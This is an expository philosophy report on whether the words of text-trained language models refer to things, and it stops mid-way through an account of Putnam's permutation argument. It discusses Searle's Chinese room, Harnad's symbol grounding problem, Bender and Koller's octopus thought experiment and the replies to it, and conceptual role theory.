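# Do the words of text-trained language models refer to anything?

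## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict how existing text continues, and it produces new text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their text contains names and nouns such as "Madrid", "apples" and "Giuseppe Peano". When a person uses these words, they stand for a city, a kind of fruit and an Italian mathematician. Philosophers call this relation between a word and a thing *reference*. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree over whether words still have it when they come from a model trained only on text.

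Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, pose the question with two cases adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In the first, ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the English sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message containing the same sentence. Luke is mistaken, because Kurt Gödel, not Peano, proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. But Luke can only be wrong about Peano if he is talking about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to the man. The ants have made no mistake, because they have said nothing. A passer-by may read the trail as a sentence, but any meaning comes from the passer-by.

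Suppose a language model now prints "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Is this like the ants' trail or like Luke's message? We can't tell from the shapes, since the ants and Luke produced the same ones. Mandelkern and Linzen think the answer depends on the word's history in a community of speakers. They claim only to have defeated one popular argument against the view that models' words refer, and they leave open whether the words do refer. They use "word" for a string that may or may not mean anything, so it is uncontroversial that models produce words.

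People who use chatbots mostly treat the output like Luke's message. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) cites the columnist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for children's camps on two awkward dates. It named almost a dozen, and Klein found that they were all real and enrolled his children in one. People who complain about chatbots treat the output the same way. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays, it produced quotations from them that she had never written. Calling those quotations fabricated assumes that the chatbot's sentences are about her essays. Such habits are fairly weak evidence, though, because people also credited ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned their remarks into questions by simple pattern matching, with far more understanding than it had.

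### Reference and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines reference as a relation between representations and objects or properties. Proper names are the standard example. Pronouns, words like "this", and words for natural kinds such as "water" are usually counted too, but it is hard to believe that every word, including "if", refers to something. Concepts, mental maps and pictures can also refer, so the question could extend beyond a model's words.

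Reference is easy to confuse with meaning. "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole" is meaningful, yet "Santa Claus" refers to nobody. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" raises a different difficulty. Both names refer to Venus, so if a name meant only its bearer, the sentence would be as uninformative as "Venus is Venus". But astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Gottlob Frege's answer, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) takes up, was to distinguish a name's sense from its reference. Followers of John Stuart Mill hold that a name's meaning is simply its bearer. One can ask whether a model's word has a referent without taking sides in this dispute. Mandelkern and Linzen say that nearly everyone thinks meaning requires reference, but this has to be a claim about language as a whole, since "Santa Claus" is meaningful without a referent.

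Reference is also different from truth. Whether Luke's sentence is true depends on what Peano did, so the name has to refer to Peano for the sentence to be true or false. A model's errors therefore do not show that its words fail to refer. Nor does accuracy show that they refer, since the ants would still have said nothing if they had traced "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete".

Understanding requires more than reference. Luke refers to Peano even though his one substantive belief about Peano is false and he could not tell Peano from Gödel. In a 2022 survey, language technology researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers on either side could consistently hold either view about reference.

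Reference does not obviously need consciousness either. The departure board at a railway station refers to trains and presumably is not conscious. Reference would need consciousness if a word refers only when someone intends it to and only conscious beings have intentions, but each of those claims needs its own argument.

### Words, speakers and tokens

A word can refer to one thing while the speaker has another in mind. Stone and Stojnić describe a Dr. X who wants a patient, Mary, to get her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at four. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, an hour later than Dr. X intended, and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. On Stone and Stojnić's view, "she", used with that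 gesture, referred to Jane, the patient in Room 9, even though Dr. X meant Mary.

*Word reference*, which Saul Kripke called semantic reference in a 1977 paper, is what a word stands for. *Speaker reference* is what someone means to pick out by using the word. Not everyone accepts that these are two sorts of reference. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, argues that Kripke's purpose in drawing the distinction does not justify it. Whether a model's words can refer may depend on how the two are related. Philosophers who follow Paul Grice try to explain what words mean in terms of what speakers mean. If they are right, a system that cannot mean anything may be unable to produce words that refer. If word reference has some other source, a model's words might refer even if the model means nothing by them.

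A second distinction concerns what counts as one word. *Type/token distinction* (Wetzel, 1998) repeats C. S. Peirce's example that English has a single word "the" in one sense, while a printed page has many in another. The single abstract word is a *type*, and the marks on the page are its *tokens*. The dispute is over whether a particular string on a screen is a token of the English name "Peano" or just looks like one. Nobody in this debate doubts that the name itself refers to Peano.

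Spelling doesn't settle whether a mark is a token of a word, or which word it is a token of. As Stone and Stojnić point out, a misspelled word is still a token of that word, and a wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" on a beach has not produced a token of any word. Sometimes two words share a spelling. The "racket" used in tennis goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began as an imitation of the sound. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues from ambiguities like this that the speaker's intentions must settle which word a token belongs to, whereas Stone and Stojnić look to the process that selected the word and the history behind it.

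### What a text-trained model receives and does

A text-trained model is a language model whose only training input is text, up to trillions of words and word pieces from web pages, books, encyclopedias and computer code. Before the text reaches the model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers call these chunks tokens, but philosophers use the same term for particular occurrences of a word, so this report calls the chunks *text tokens* and the occurrences *word tokens*. A common word is usually one text token and a rare word several. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that GPT-3's tokenizer treats "940" as one token and "941" as two. The chunk "aph" stands for nothing, so the question of whether a model's words refer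 is about the longer strings that such chunks spell.

The model turns each text token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. From the vectors of the text so far it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary that might come next. After "The cat is on the", a well-trained model might make "mat" the most likely. At first the numbers that govern the computation, called parameters or weights, are random, and the predictions are no better than chance. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually follows in the text, and then changes all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Van Duijn and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible as

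L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the text token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account, and Θ stands for the weights. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds zero to the sum. At probability 1/2 it adds about −0.69 (using natural logarithms), and at 1/100 about −4.6. The sum therefore rises as the model puts more probability on what people really wrote.

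Every u in that formula is a piece of text, and no term measures whether a sentence is true or whether there is a cat. Critics therefore object that such a model has access only to *form*, the observable side of language (letters, tokens or sounds) considered separately from what it is about. They add that form alone does not determine what words refer to, as the ants' trail seems to illustrate.

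This first stage, pretraining, produces a model that is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions and good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Millière and Buckner describe in three stages. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns from these rankings to give answers a numerical score, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This process can add information that was not in the original text. A rater who knows some logic can mark down the claim that Peano proved incompleteness, and her knowledge then has a small effect on the weights, but only through the score given to a string of text. The model still has no contact with Peano, or with a cat, except through what people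 write and how they rate its answers.

The weights stay fixed after training. To write, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, chooses one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

Because chatbots produce text this way, their designers' plans for a given sentence can't explain what its words refer to, if they refer to anything. Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots with older programs that fill in a bank's form letters or a station's signs. Engineers built those programs to put particular data into words, so it is natural to say that the words mean what the engineers designed them to convey. A chatbot's designers never decided that "Peano" should appear in a given answer, or what it should tell the reader there.

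A text token gets the same vector from the table every time. If "bank" is a single text token, it starts with the same numbers in "The swimmer sat on the river bank" as in "She took her money to the bank". (Models also add information about the token's position in the text.) The vector then passes through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "river" affects the result in one sentence and "money" in the other. After a few layers, the two occurrences of "bank" have different vectors. These computed vectors are the model's *internal states*. They exist only while the model processes a particular text, and experimenters can read and change them. The table entry could at best record something about "bank" in general, while an internal state might carry information about the bank that this sentence is about.

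### Three questions in one

"Do language models refer?" can now be divided into three questions:

1. Do the words in the output refer? That is, does the string "Peano" on the screen stand for Peano?
2. Do the model's internal states refer? Is anything in the vectors computed along the way about Peano?
3. Does the model itself refer, as Luke does when he uses a name to talk about someone?

In people, what a word refers to, what the speaker is talking about and what the speaker is thinking about are usually the same, which is why the three questions sound like one. But they can differ even in people. Someone thinking of a tennis racket may say "tennis bat" by a slip of the tongue, so that the thought is about a racket but the word spoken is the word for a bat. In Dr. X's case, the speaker's reference differs from the word's. The three are even easier to separate in machines. If a photocopier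 copies Luke's message, the name on the copy presumably still refers to Peano, though no state of the copier is about him and the copier is not talking about anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen address the first question and explicitly leave the third aside. Stone and Stojnić do the same. They argue that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is meaningful when Claude produces it, and set aside whether Claude means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) is closer to the second question. It starts from the observation that words in human language already have reference, stabilised by earlier speakers, and asks whether training can turn this reference into numerical structures that the model uses. Two writers can therefore seem to contradict each other about whether chatbots refer when one is writing about the printed words and the other about the speaker.

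Many current language models take images and sound as well as text, and some run code or search the web and receive the results. Philosophers still have good reason to start with text-only models. If a model has a camera and its word "apple" seems to refer, it is hard to tell whether the images were needed or the text would have been enough. A text-only model isolates the question of whether a word can refer when its user has had no perceptual contact with anything the word is about. That question remains open for the newer systems too, because much of their output concerns things they have encountered only in text, such as the incompleteness of arithmetic.

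Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a human being in the same isolation. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only link to the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. In time he writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined the community of speakers and is referring to Peano. If so, lack of sensory contact with the world does not by itself prevent reference. However, Izzy has advantages over a model: he has a human brain, he seems to want to get out, and other people can answer what he writes, whereas in pretraining a model only receives text that people wrote to one another. Someone who grants that Izzy refers could still think that a model's words do not, but would need to identify a relevant difference other than sensory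 contact, which both lack.

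## Thought experiments about learning from form alone

Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to judge that Izzy refers to Peano, although Izzy has encountered the world only as text on a screen. Other thought experiments invite the opposite judgement. In each, someone works with a language, or studies it at length, without ever learning what it is about. The learners in these cases receive different inputs, and the cases support different conclusions, though critics of language models often cite them together.

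### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story didn't include this detail. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle replied by imagining himself doing the computer's work.

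Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch and a third, with rules in English for matching symbols only by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. When he reads a story in English, he knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese he knows only which symbols follow which.

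The man in the room therefore has the symbols and complete rules for using them, but does not know what they stand for. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because its symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". If he is right, this applies to a trained language model as much as to a handwritten program.

A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also accuses his critics of assuming without argument that the system understands. That seems fair, but the man's ignorance is also fairly weak evidence that the system doesn't understand, since someone can carry out a process without knowing everything it achieves.

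Another reply is to put the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle points out that this gives up the claim that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding, since it adds causal connections with the world. He also doesn't think the connections help. Some of the symbols that reach him in the room would come from the camera, but he wouldn't know that, and they would look like more squiggles. On this view, a model that processes images is no better off than one trained only on text, so anyone who thinks that text in particular is too little needs a different argument.

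The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed one such thought experiment in 1990. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes it as the task of learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary alone. The learner can look up any word, but the definition contains only more Chinese words, and so do the definitions of those words. Chinese has to be the learner's first language because someone who already spoke another language might manage to decode the dictionary.

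Harnad called this difficulty the *symbol grounding problem*. A Chinese speaker can interpret the dictionary, but its meaning is then "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as Harnad put it (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He asked how symbols could have meaning for the system that uses them. Unlike Searle, he thought the right connections to the senses would help. He proposed that some symbols rest on two kinds of non-symbolic representation, one that resembles the sensory properties of things and one that captures the features that all members of a category share.

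Not every word needs its own sensory connection. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, notes that the regress of definitions stops once the learner has grounded enough of the defining words, and it uses graph theory to study how many words are enough. So Harnad's problem is compatible with learning most of a vocabulary from text, provided that some of it is learned in another way.

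### The octopus and the library

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models, which researchers had begun to describe as "understanding" language. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, they argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. The paper won an award at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

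In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyperintelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and at first knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then O cuts B off and answers in B's place. O can receive as much of the conversation as it likes, but it has no experience of what the two people talk about and can't see what they do with one another's messages.

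O handles small talk well. Then A builds a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for making one and asks what B thinks. O might still pass as B by replying with vague praise. Later an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller think O would be no use, because it can't work out what to do with bears and sticks. In lecture slides, Bender gives O's part to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A says a bear is chasing her and all she has is a stick, and GPT-2 replies, "You're not going to get away with this!"

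The slides describe a later thought experiment, the National Library of Thailand, as a 2023 update of the octopus. *Trip to the library* (2025), a post on the blog Observational Epidemiology, quotes Bender's essay about it at length. In it, you are in the library and don't know Thai or its script. You have food and unlimited time but nobody to talk to, and Bender has removed every book that contains pictures or any other writing system. Could you learn to understand written Thai?

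People suggest various strategies. You might find the most common strings and guess that they are words like "and" or "the", but even this is hard because Thai doesn't put spaces between words, and such words reveal little about content. You might notice which strings are common in one section of the library and rare in the others, but then you would have words for a topic without knowing what the topic was. Or you might find a book whose layout shows that it is a translation of one you know well. Bender says that this brings in outside information, which a language model doesn't have. She allows that you could learn what Thai looks like, and perhaps write something that a Thai speaker could make sense of, but thinks you would still have no access to the knowledge in the books.

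The learner in the library is a human being, so the strangeness of an octopus's mind cannot explain the failure. But Bender does not emphasise that the translation strategy could work only because the Thai text has enough structure for a reader to match it with something familiar. The library therefore supports Harnad's point that a learner needs some connection outside the text more than it supports the idea that the text contains nothing to connect. A person's failure there is also a poor guide to what a model could do. A commenter on the blog observes that a person in the library could not answer questions about a Thai sentence, while a language model has a good chance of answering well.

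Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a related claim in 2021 when they called language models "stochastic parrots". In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) repeats their definition of a system that puts together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning". She also denies that a model's text is grounded in any model of the world. The octopus argument doesn't need this second claim, because O could build an elaborate internal model of the islands and still, by Bender and Koller's standard, know no meanings. Bender maintains her view in her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), where she uses the octopus again and insists that the meaning is not in the text, because people make meaning together when they communicate.

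### The argument behind the octopus

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what people use expressions to get across. M contains each pair (e, i) where people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an utterance means getting from e to the right i. If a guest says "It's cold in here" because she wants you to close the window, you have to work out that this is what she wants. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning, which an expression keeps from one use to the next, but they hold that this too must connect to something outside language.

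The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and the intents concern things outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
3. A learner who does not already know the language cannot work out from expressions alone what lies on the other side of the relation.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

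Bender and Koller illustrate the third premise with a programming language. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. They think it must fail if we then ask it to run a program, because the code doesn't include information about how to execute it. They also imagine a model that trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and ask whether it could say how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

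The second premise is true of pretraining on text, more or less by stipulation, so the dispute is about the other two.

### How much evidence is there in text?

One complaint about the octopus thought experiment is that O is exposed to too little language. Two islanders who have never met a bear may never have mentioned one, while a language model's training data include an enormous number of sentences about bears, sticks and injuries. This difference weakens the intuition that O would be helpless, but it doesn't directly challenge the third premise, because Bender and Koller let O listen for as long as it likes and say that no amount of form would be enough. They argue that O could not get by on stored replies because people constantly have new things to communicate.

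Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) makes the better objection that text contains evidence about more than text. Programmers check their code with short tests called unit tests. One might read assertEquals(add(2, 3), 5), which checks that the function "add" returns 5 when given 2 and 3. To predict the 5, a model has to work out what the function does. Bender and Koller had already replied to this objection that the developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret unit tests, and that the learner would then have partial grounding as well as form. Michael answers that unit tests are easy to recognise by their form, and that a model comes across them simply by predicting text. He seems to be right, since no one has to tell the model that these lines are special.

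However, Java is an easier case than English because a program's output is itself a string, so a unit test can include it beside the code. English words often refer to physical objects, such as coconuts, which can't be included in text.

Another of Michael's examples is closer to the problem of reference. Suppose O has learned where every colour word falls on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what "light", "warm" or any of these words mean. It then swims ashore, and A shows it examples of light, warm and saturated colours and their opposites. O can now use "lavender" correctly without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael thinks the only acceptable answer to when O learned the word is "partly underwater, and partly on land". He quotes Bender as agreeing that a toehold outside the text, combined with the structure of language,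 could in principle get a learner "a long ways".

If this is right, Bender and Koller's conclusion is too strong as a claim about how much a learner can pick up from text. O may learn nearly everything about "lavender" from text while still underwater. But a text-trained model never gets the experience outside text that O would get by coming ashore. The example shows how little more O would need, and leaves open whether its word stands for a colour before then. Michael suggests that the missing piece might be built into the learner, as a general bias towards some interpretations over others, since every learning system has some such bias. But he adds that a learner that can only observe may be unable to tell causes from correlations, for example if programmers tend to choose certain kinds of numbers for their tests.

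The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy, in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), thinks that a preference for simple theories might be enough. Astronomers once watched lights move across the sky without knowing why, and they tried some bad theories before finding better ones. Kepler relied largely on observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why the octopus couldn't look in the same way for the simplest account of a world that would produce these messages. The comparison shows that a learner can discover hidden causes without experimenting, but the astronomers could already point at the lights their theories were about. Guerzhoy also asks students what the octopus could infer by comparing messages with the tides, or with day and night. Such comparisons would connect the octopus to the world outside the text. A text-trained model has no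 such connection, since even a date in a document is just more text to it.

A third reply relies on experiments showing that relations among a language model's vectors for words resemble relations among the vectors that image-processing models compute from pictures. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) names Anders Søgaard as someone who answers the octopus thought experiment this way. Søgaard's idea is that people's use of words reflects the world they live in, so the pattern among the words can reveal what the words refer to. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) finds that what a model learns from text is related to what another learns from images, and uses this result against Bender and Koller's example of the unlabelled photographs, which assumes no such relation. *The Representational Alignment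 Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that a mapping from text vectors to image vectors can retrieve the right visual concept from its textual representation alone.

These results count heavily against the idea that form contains no information about what words stand for, but they don't yet establish Søgaard's conclusion. Researchers usually fit such a mapping using some words whose matching images they already know, and those pairs provide the kind of help that A gave O on the beach. Even if a computer could find the mapping without any pairs, someone would still have to explain why the existence of a good mapping makes a word refer. The mapping lets an investigator work out what the word refers to, but it isn't obvious that it does more. That depends on whether relations among words can fix what they stand for. Søgaard's reply therefore succeeds against the third premise as a claim about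 information, but it needs a theory of reference to overturn the argument's conclusion.

### Does the definition decide the matter?

Some of Bender and Koller's readers think that the argument depends mostly on its first premise. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), their definition means that a system which deals only with forms fails to understand "by definition". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds their proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not under others. It notes the strange consequence that a translation program could build a rich, structured model of the world from language alone, consult it whenever it interprets a sentence, and still be translating without any access to meaning.

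Someone could accept this consequence, but then the claim that models don't learn meaning is much more about where their information came from than about what they can do with it. The octopus thought experiment is also most persuasive to people who already assume that only causal or informational connections with the world can connect a representation to a thing, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* notes. People who reject that assumption have no reason to find it decisive.

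The definition creates another difficulty for the question of whether the words refer, because communicative intents belong to speakers. If O has none and can't recover A's, then O doesn't understand A and perhaps isn't talking about anything, but "coconut" in O's message could still stand for coconuts. Luke refers to Peano despite knowing next to nothing about him. O produces "coconut" because A and B used that word for coconuts, so the word in O's message might inherit its reference from theirs. The ants' trail has no such history. Searle's man raises the same question, since his answers might contain the Chinese word for hamburgers without his knowing it.

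In her slides, Bender does take the further step, attributing any meaning that A finds in O's messages to A's own work as a listener. O's messages would then no more refer to anything than the ants' trail does. But O's ignorance alone doesn't establish this. Bender would also have to show that a word can refer only if whoever produces it knows what it refers to or intends something by it.

### Would the octopus get caught?

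Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and they predict that it would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Searle makes no such prediction, and the man in his room always answers as well as a native speaker. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) retells the octopus story so that the islanders might never notice the switch, but still concludes that the octopus assigns no meaning to its messages. One can therefore accept the claim about meaning without accepting the prediction.

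The specific form of the prediction has done badly. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 some simple arithmetic, which it got wrong, and argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, also trained only on text, came out the same year. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen found that GPT-3 answered their arithmetic questions correctly and, after careful prompting, gave reasonable advice about the bear. Guerzhoy cites later work in which small models learned to add integers, and concludes that the prediction was wrong.

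Current chatbots can do much harder arithmetic, work out what many programs will print, and discuss the design of a coconut catapult sensibly. They do well enough on unfamiliar problems that they can't, in general, be repeating stored replies. But they are a less clean test than GPT-3, because many have also trained on images or on the results of running code. No one has tested the Java example quite as Bender and Koller described it, since real code on GitHub comes with unit tests.

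The general prediction, that a form-only learner would fail some unspecified test, is harder to refute. Each test such a learner passes makes the prediction less plausible but does not contradict it. If a model trained only on text passed every test anyone could devise, however, Bender and Koller would have to give up one of their claims. They would have to accept either that the model had learned meaning from form or that a system can pass without meaning. The second option would put them in Searle's position, and no performance could then be evidence against their view.

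Failures are hard to interpret too. BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, completed "A robin is a ___" with "bird", but its top two choices for "A robin is not a ___" were "robin" and "bird". This looks like a failure to understand "not". Michael points out that the training task was to predict what people write, and people often leave out obvious truths and report odd things instead. They may well write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk". A model can therefore give false answers because it is doing a different task from the one the experimenter has in mind. Bender has said that the octopus was meant to show what a model's input lacks, and that whether it could fool A wasn't really the point.

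Researchers split almost evenly on the underlying question in the survey mentioned earlier. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP) whether a text-only model with enough data and computing power could understand language in "some non-trivial sense". The results come from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the ACL's members, and researchers from Asia and the Pacific were under-represented. The survey ran in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed considerably since. The question's broad wording also made it easier to agree, because a researcher could think that a model might learn how words relate to one another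 and still doubt that any of its words referred to anything.

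## Whether relations among words can fix what they stand for

Learning how words relate to one another seems different from learning what they refer to, so a language model might do the first without ever doing the second. But some cognitive scientists think that a word gets most of its meaning from its relations to other words and concepts. If they are right, enough of these relations might also settle what the word refers to.

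### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use *conceptual role* theory to defend language models. On this theory, a concept's meaning depends on how it relates to other concepts and what part it plays in reasoning. In an example they take from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can say little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation are not meaningless.

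Many of their examples are concepts of things nobody perceives. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referents. You can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists, and about a perpetual motion machine although none could exist. You can even infer that the king of San Francisco would probably live somewhere nice, although there is no such king.

"Postage stamp" looks like an easier case for reference because everyone can picture one. People can also recognise stamps unlike the ones they picture, because they know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a stamp could be made of clear glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online, and that intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considers all these possibilities when learning the word. When credit cards changed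 what counts as payment, everyone knew straight away that they could use them to buy stamps.

A text-trained model could learn many of these relations. Piantadosi and Hill argue that people's conceptual roles produced the text, so the text is evidence about those roles, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. They think a model's training data and architecture don't determine which meanings it has, so one must examine how its internal states relate to each other. They don't claim that models have everything that people have. They treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's conceptual role, which matters for only some concepts.

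The examples show that a word can be meaningful without a referent, as "Santa Claus" already did. They do less to show that a whole language could be meaningful without any reference. "Aphid-sized accordion" gets its meaning from "aphid" and "accordion", which both refer to things that exist. The stamp example is mostly about how people decide what counts as a stamp, and the word still refers to stamps, including those nobody has imagined yet. Piantadosi and Hill say that having the right relationships allows you to determine the reference. That claim is stronger than the claim that models have some kind of meaning, and it is the one that matters for whether their words refer.

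A model may also lack the right relations. As Millière and Buckner note, conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inference, as well as to how concepts combine. Similarity between vectors may not be enough. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, but you can't infer one from the other. The theory works best for logical words. On many versions of it, someone grasps "and" by following two rules: infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer A (or B) from "A and B". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* considers this case but maintains that "and" is meaningless when a model produces it. Even if that is wrong, "and" doesn't refer to anything, so mastering it wouldn't settle the question about "Peano".

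Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, defend models more modestly. They think critics wrongly assume that understanding is a single thing, which a system either has or lacks. Understanding "door" can mean using the word correctly in sentences, pointing out a door, or realising that someone who calls "door!" while carrying a heavy box wants the door opened. A person who knows what "door" refers to can still miss the request and reply "yes, it is". Sahlgren and Carlsson credit text-trained models with the structural understanding that lets someone use a word coherently, and see no theoretical reason why this shouldn't count as real understanding. But they accept that such a model couldn't recognise a door. This leaves open whether its words refer, because a speaker can refer to something without being able to recognise it, as Luke's ignorance of Peano shows.

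### Do words refer at all?

A different response is that people refer to things, but words themselves do not. The cognitive scientists Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy took this line in *On the referential capacity of language models*, a 2024 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. They credit the point to the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Baggio and Murphy are *internalists*, who explain meaning by what happens in speakers' minds and not by connections between words and things. On their view, words are instructions to the mental systems that people use for thinking and planning.

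Baggio and Murphy complain that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only proper names and words for natural kinds. If you trace the history of "democracy" or "love", they say, you end up at a concept, not an object. "Here" and "now" need a speaker with a location, and it is unclear where a language model is. "Lion" doesn't refer to anything by itself, although someone can use "that lion" to refer. They also describe John and James hunting each other. It may be true that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. They argue that no single event in the world could be both skilful and not skilful, so the adverbs must reflect how people think about events. This doesn't seem to follow, since one could say that there were two chases.

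Baggio and Murphy don't think internalism helps the case for language models, even though it makes meaning independent of contact with the world. They say that models lack the cognitive systems that give words their meaning in people, and conclude that neither models nor their words can refer. However, they also accept Mandelkern and Linzen's claim for a narrow class of expressions, and they worry that if machine text were about nothing, a model's biography of Peano would be false only under its readers' interpretations. They suggest that the characters a chatbot plays, rather than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community. These concessions are hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

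If words never refer, then Luke's "Peano" doesn't refer either, and Luke differs from the ants only in what goes on in his mind. The question would then be what makes Luke's thought a thought about Peano. An internalist who answers that it depends on how his concept of Peano relates to his other concepts faces the same objection as someone who says that what a word refers to depends on how it relates to other words.

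### Permuting the objects

Hilary Putnam developed the objection in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that even if we knew the truth value of every sentence in a language, this would not settle what its words refer to. A world with three objects is enough to see why. Suppose that it contains only Peano, Gödel and Madrid, and that these sentences are true:

- Peano is a mathematician.
- Madrid is a city.
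- Gödel was born after Peano.
- No city is a mathematician.

Now replace each object with another. Wherever the usual interpretation has Peano, put Gödel. Where it has Gödel, put Madrid, and where it has Madrid, put Peano. Do the same to the things that the predicates apply to:

| Word | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Peano" | Peano | Gödel |
| "Gödel" | Gödel | Madrid |
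| "Madrid" | Madrid | Peano |
| "mathematician" | Peano and Gödel | Gödel and Madrid |
| "city" | Madrid | Peano |
| "was born after" | Gödel, in relation to Peano | Madrid, in relation to Gödel |

"Peano is a mathematician" is still true, because "Peano" now stands for Gödel and "mathematician" now applies to Gödel. "Madrid is a city" is true because "Madrid" stands for Peano and "city" applies to Peano. "Gödel was born after Peano" is true because "was born after" now holds between Madrid and Gödel. "Nothing is both a city and a mathematician" is true because "city" applies only to Peano, and "mathematician" only to Gödel and Madrid. False sentences also stay false. "Gödel is a city" is false because "Gödel" now stands for Madrid, and "city" no longer applies to Madrid.

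The trick works for any number of objects. Let I be the usual interpretation, so that I(a) is the thing a name *a* stands for and I(F) is the set of things a predicate *F* applies to. Let π be a permutation, which sends each object to an object and never sends two to the same one. Define a new interpretation J by

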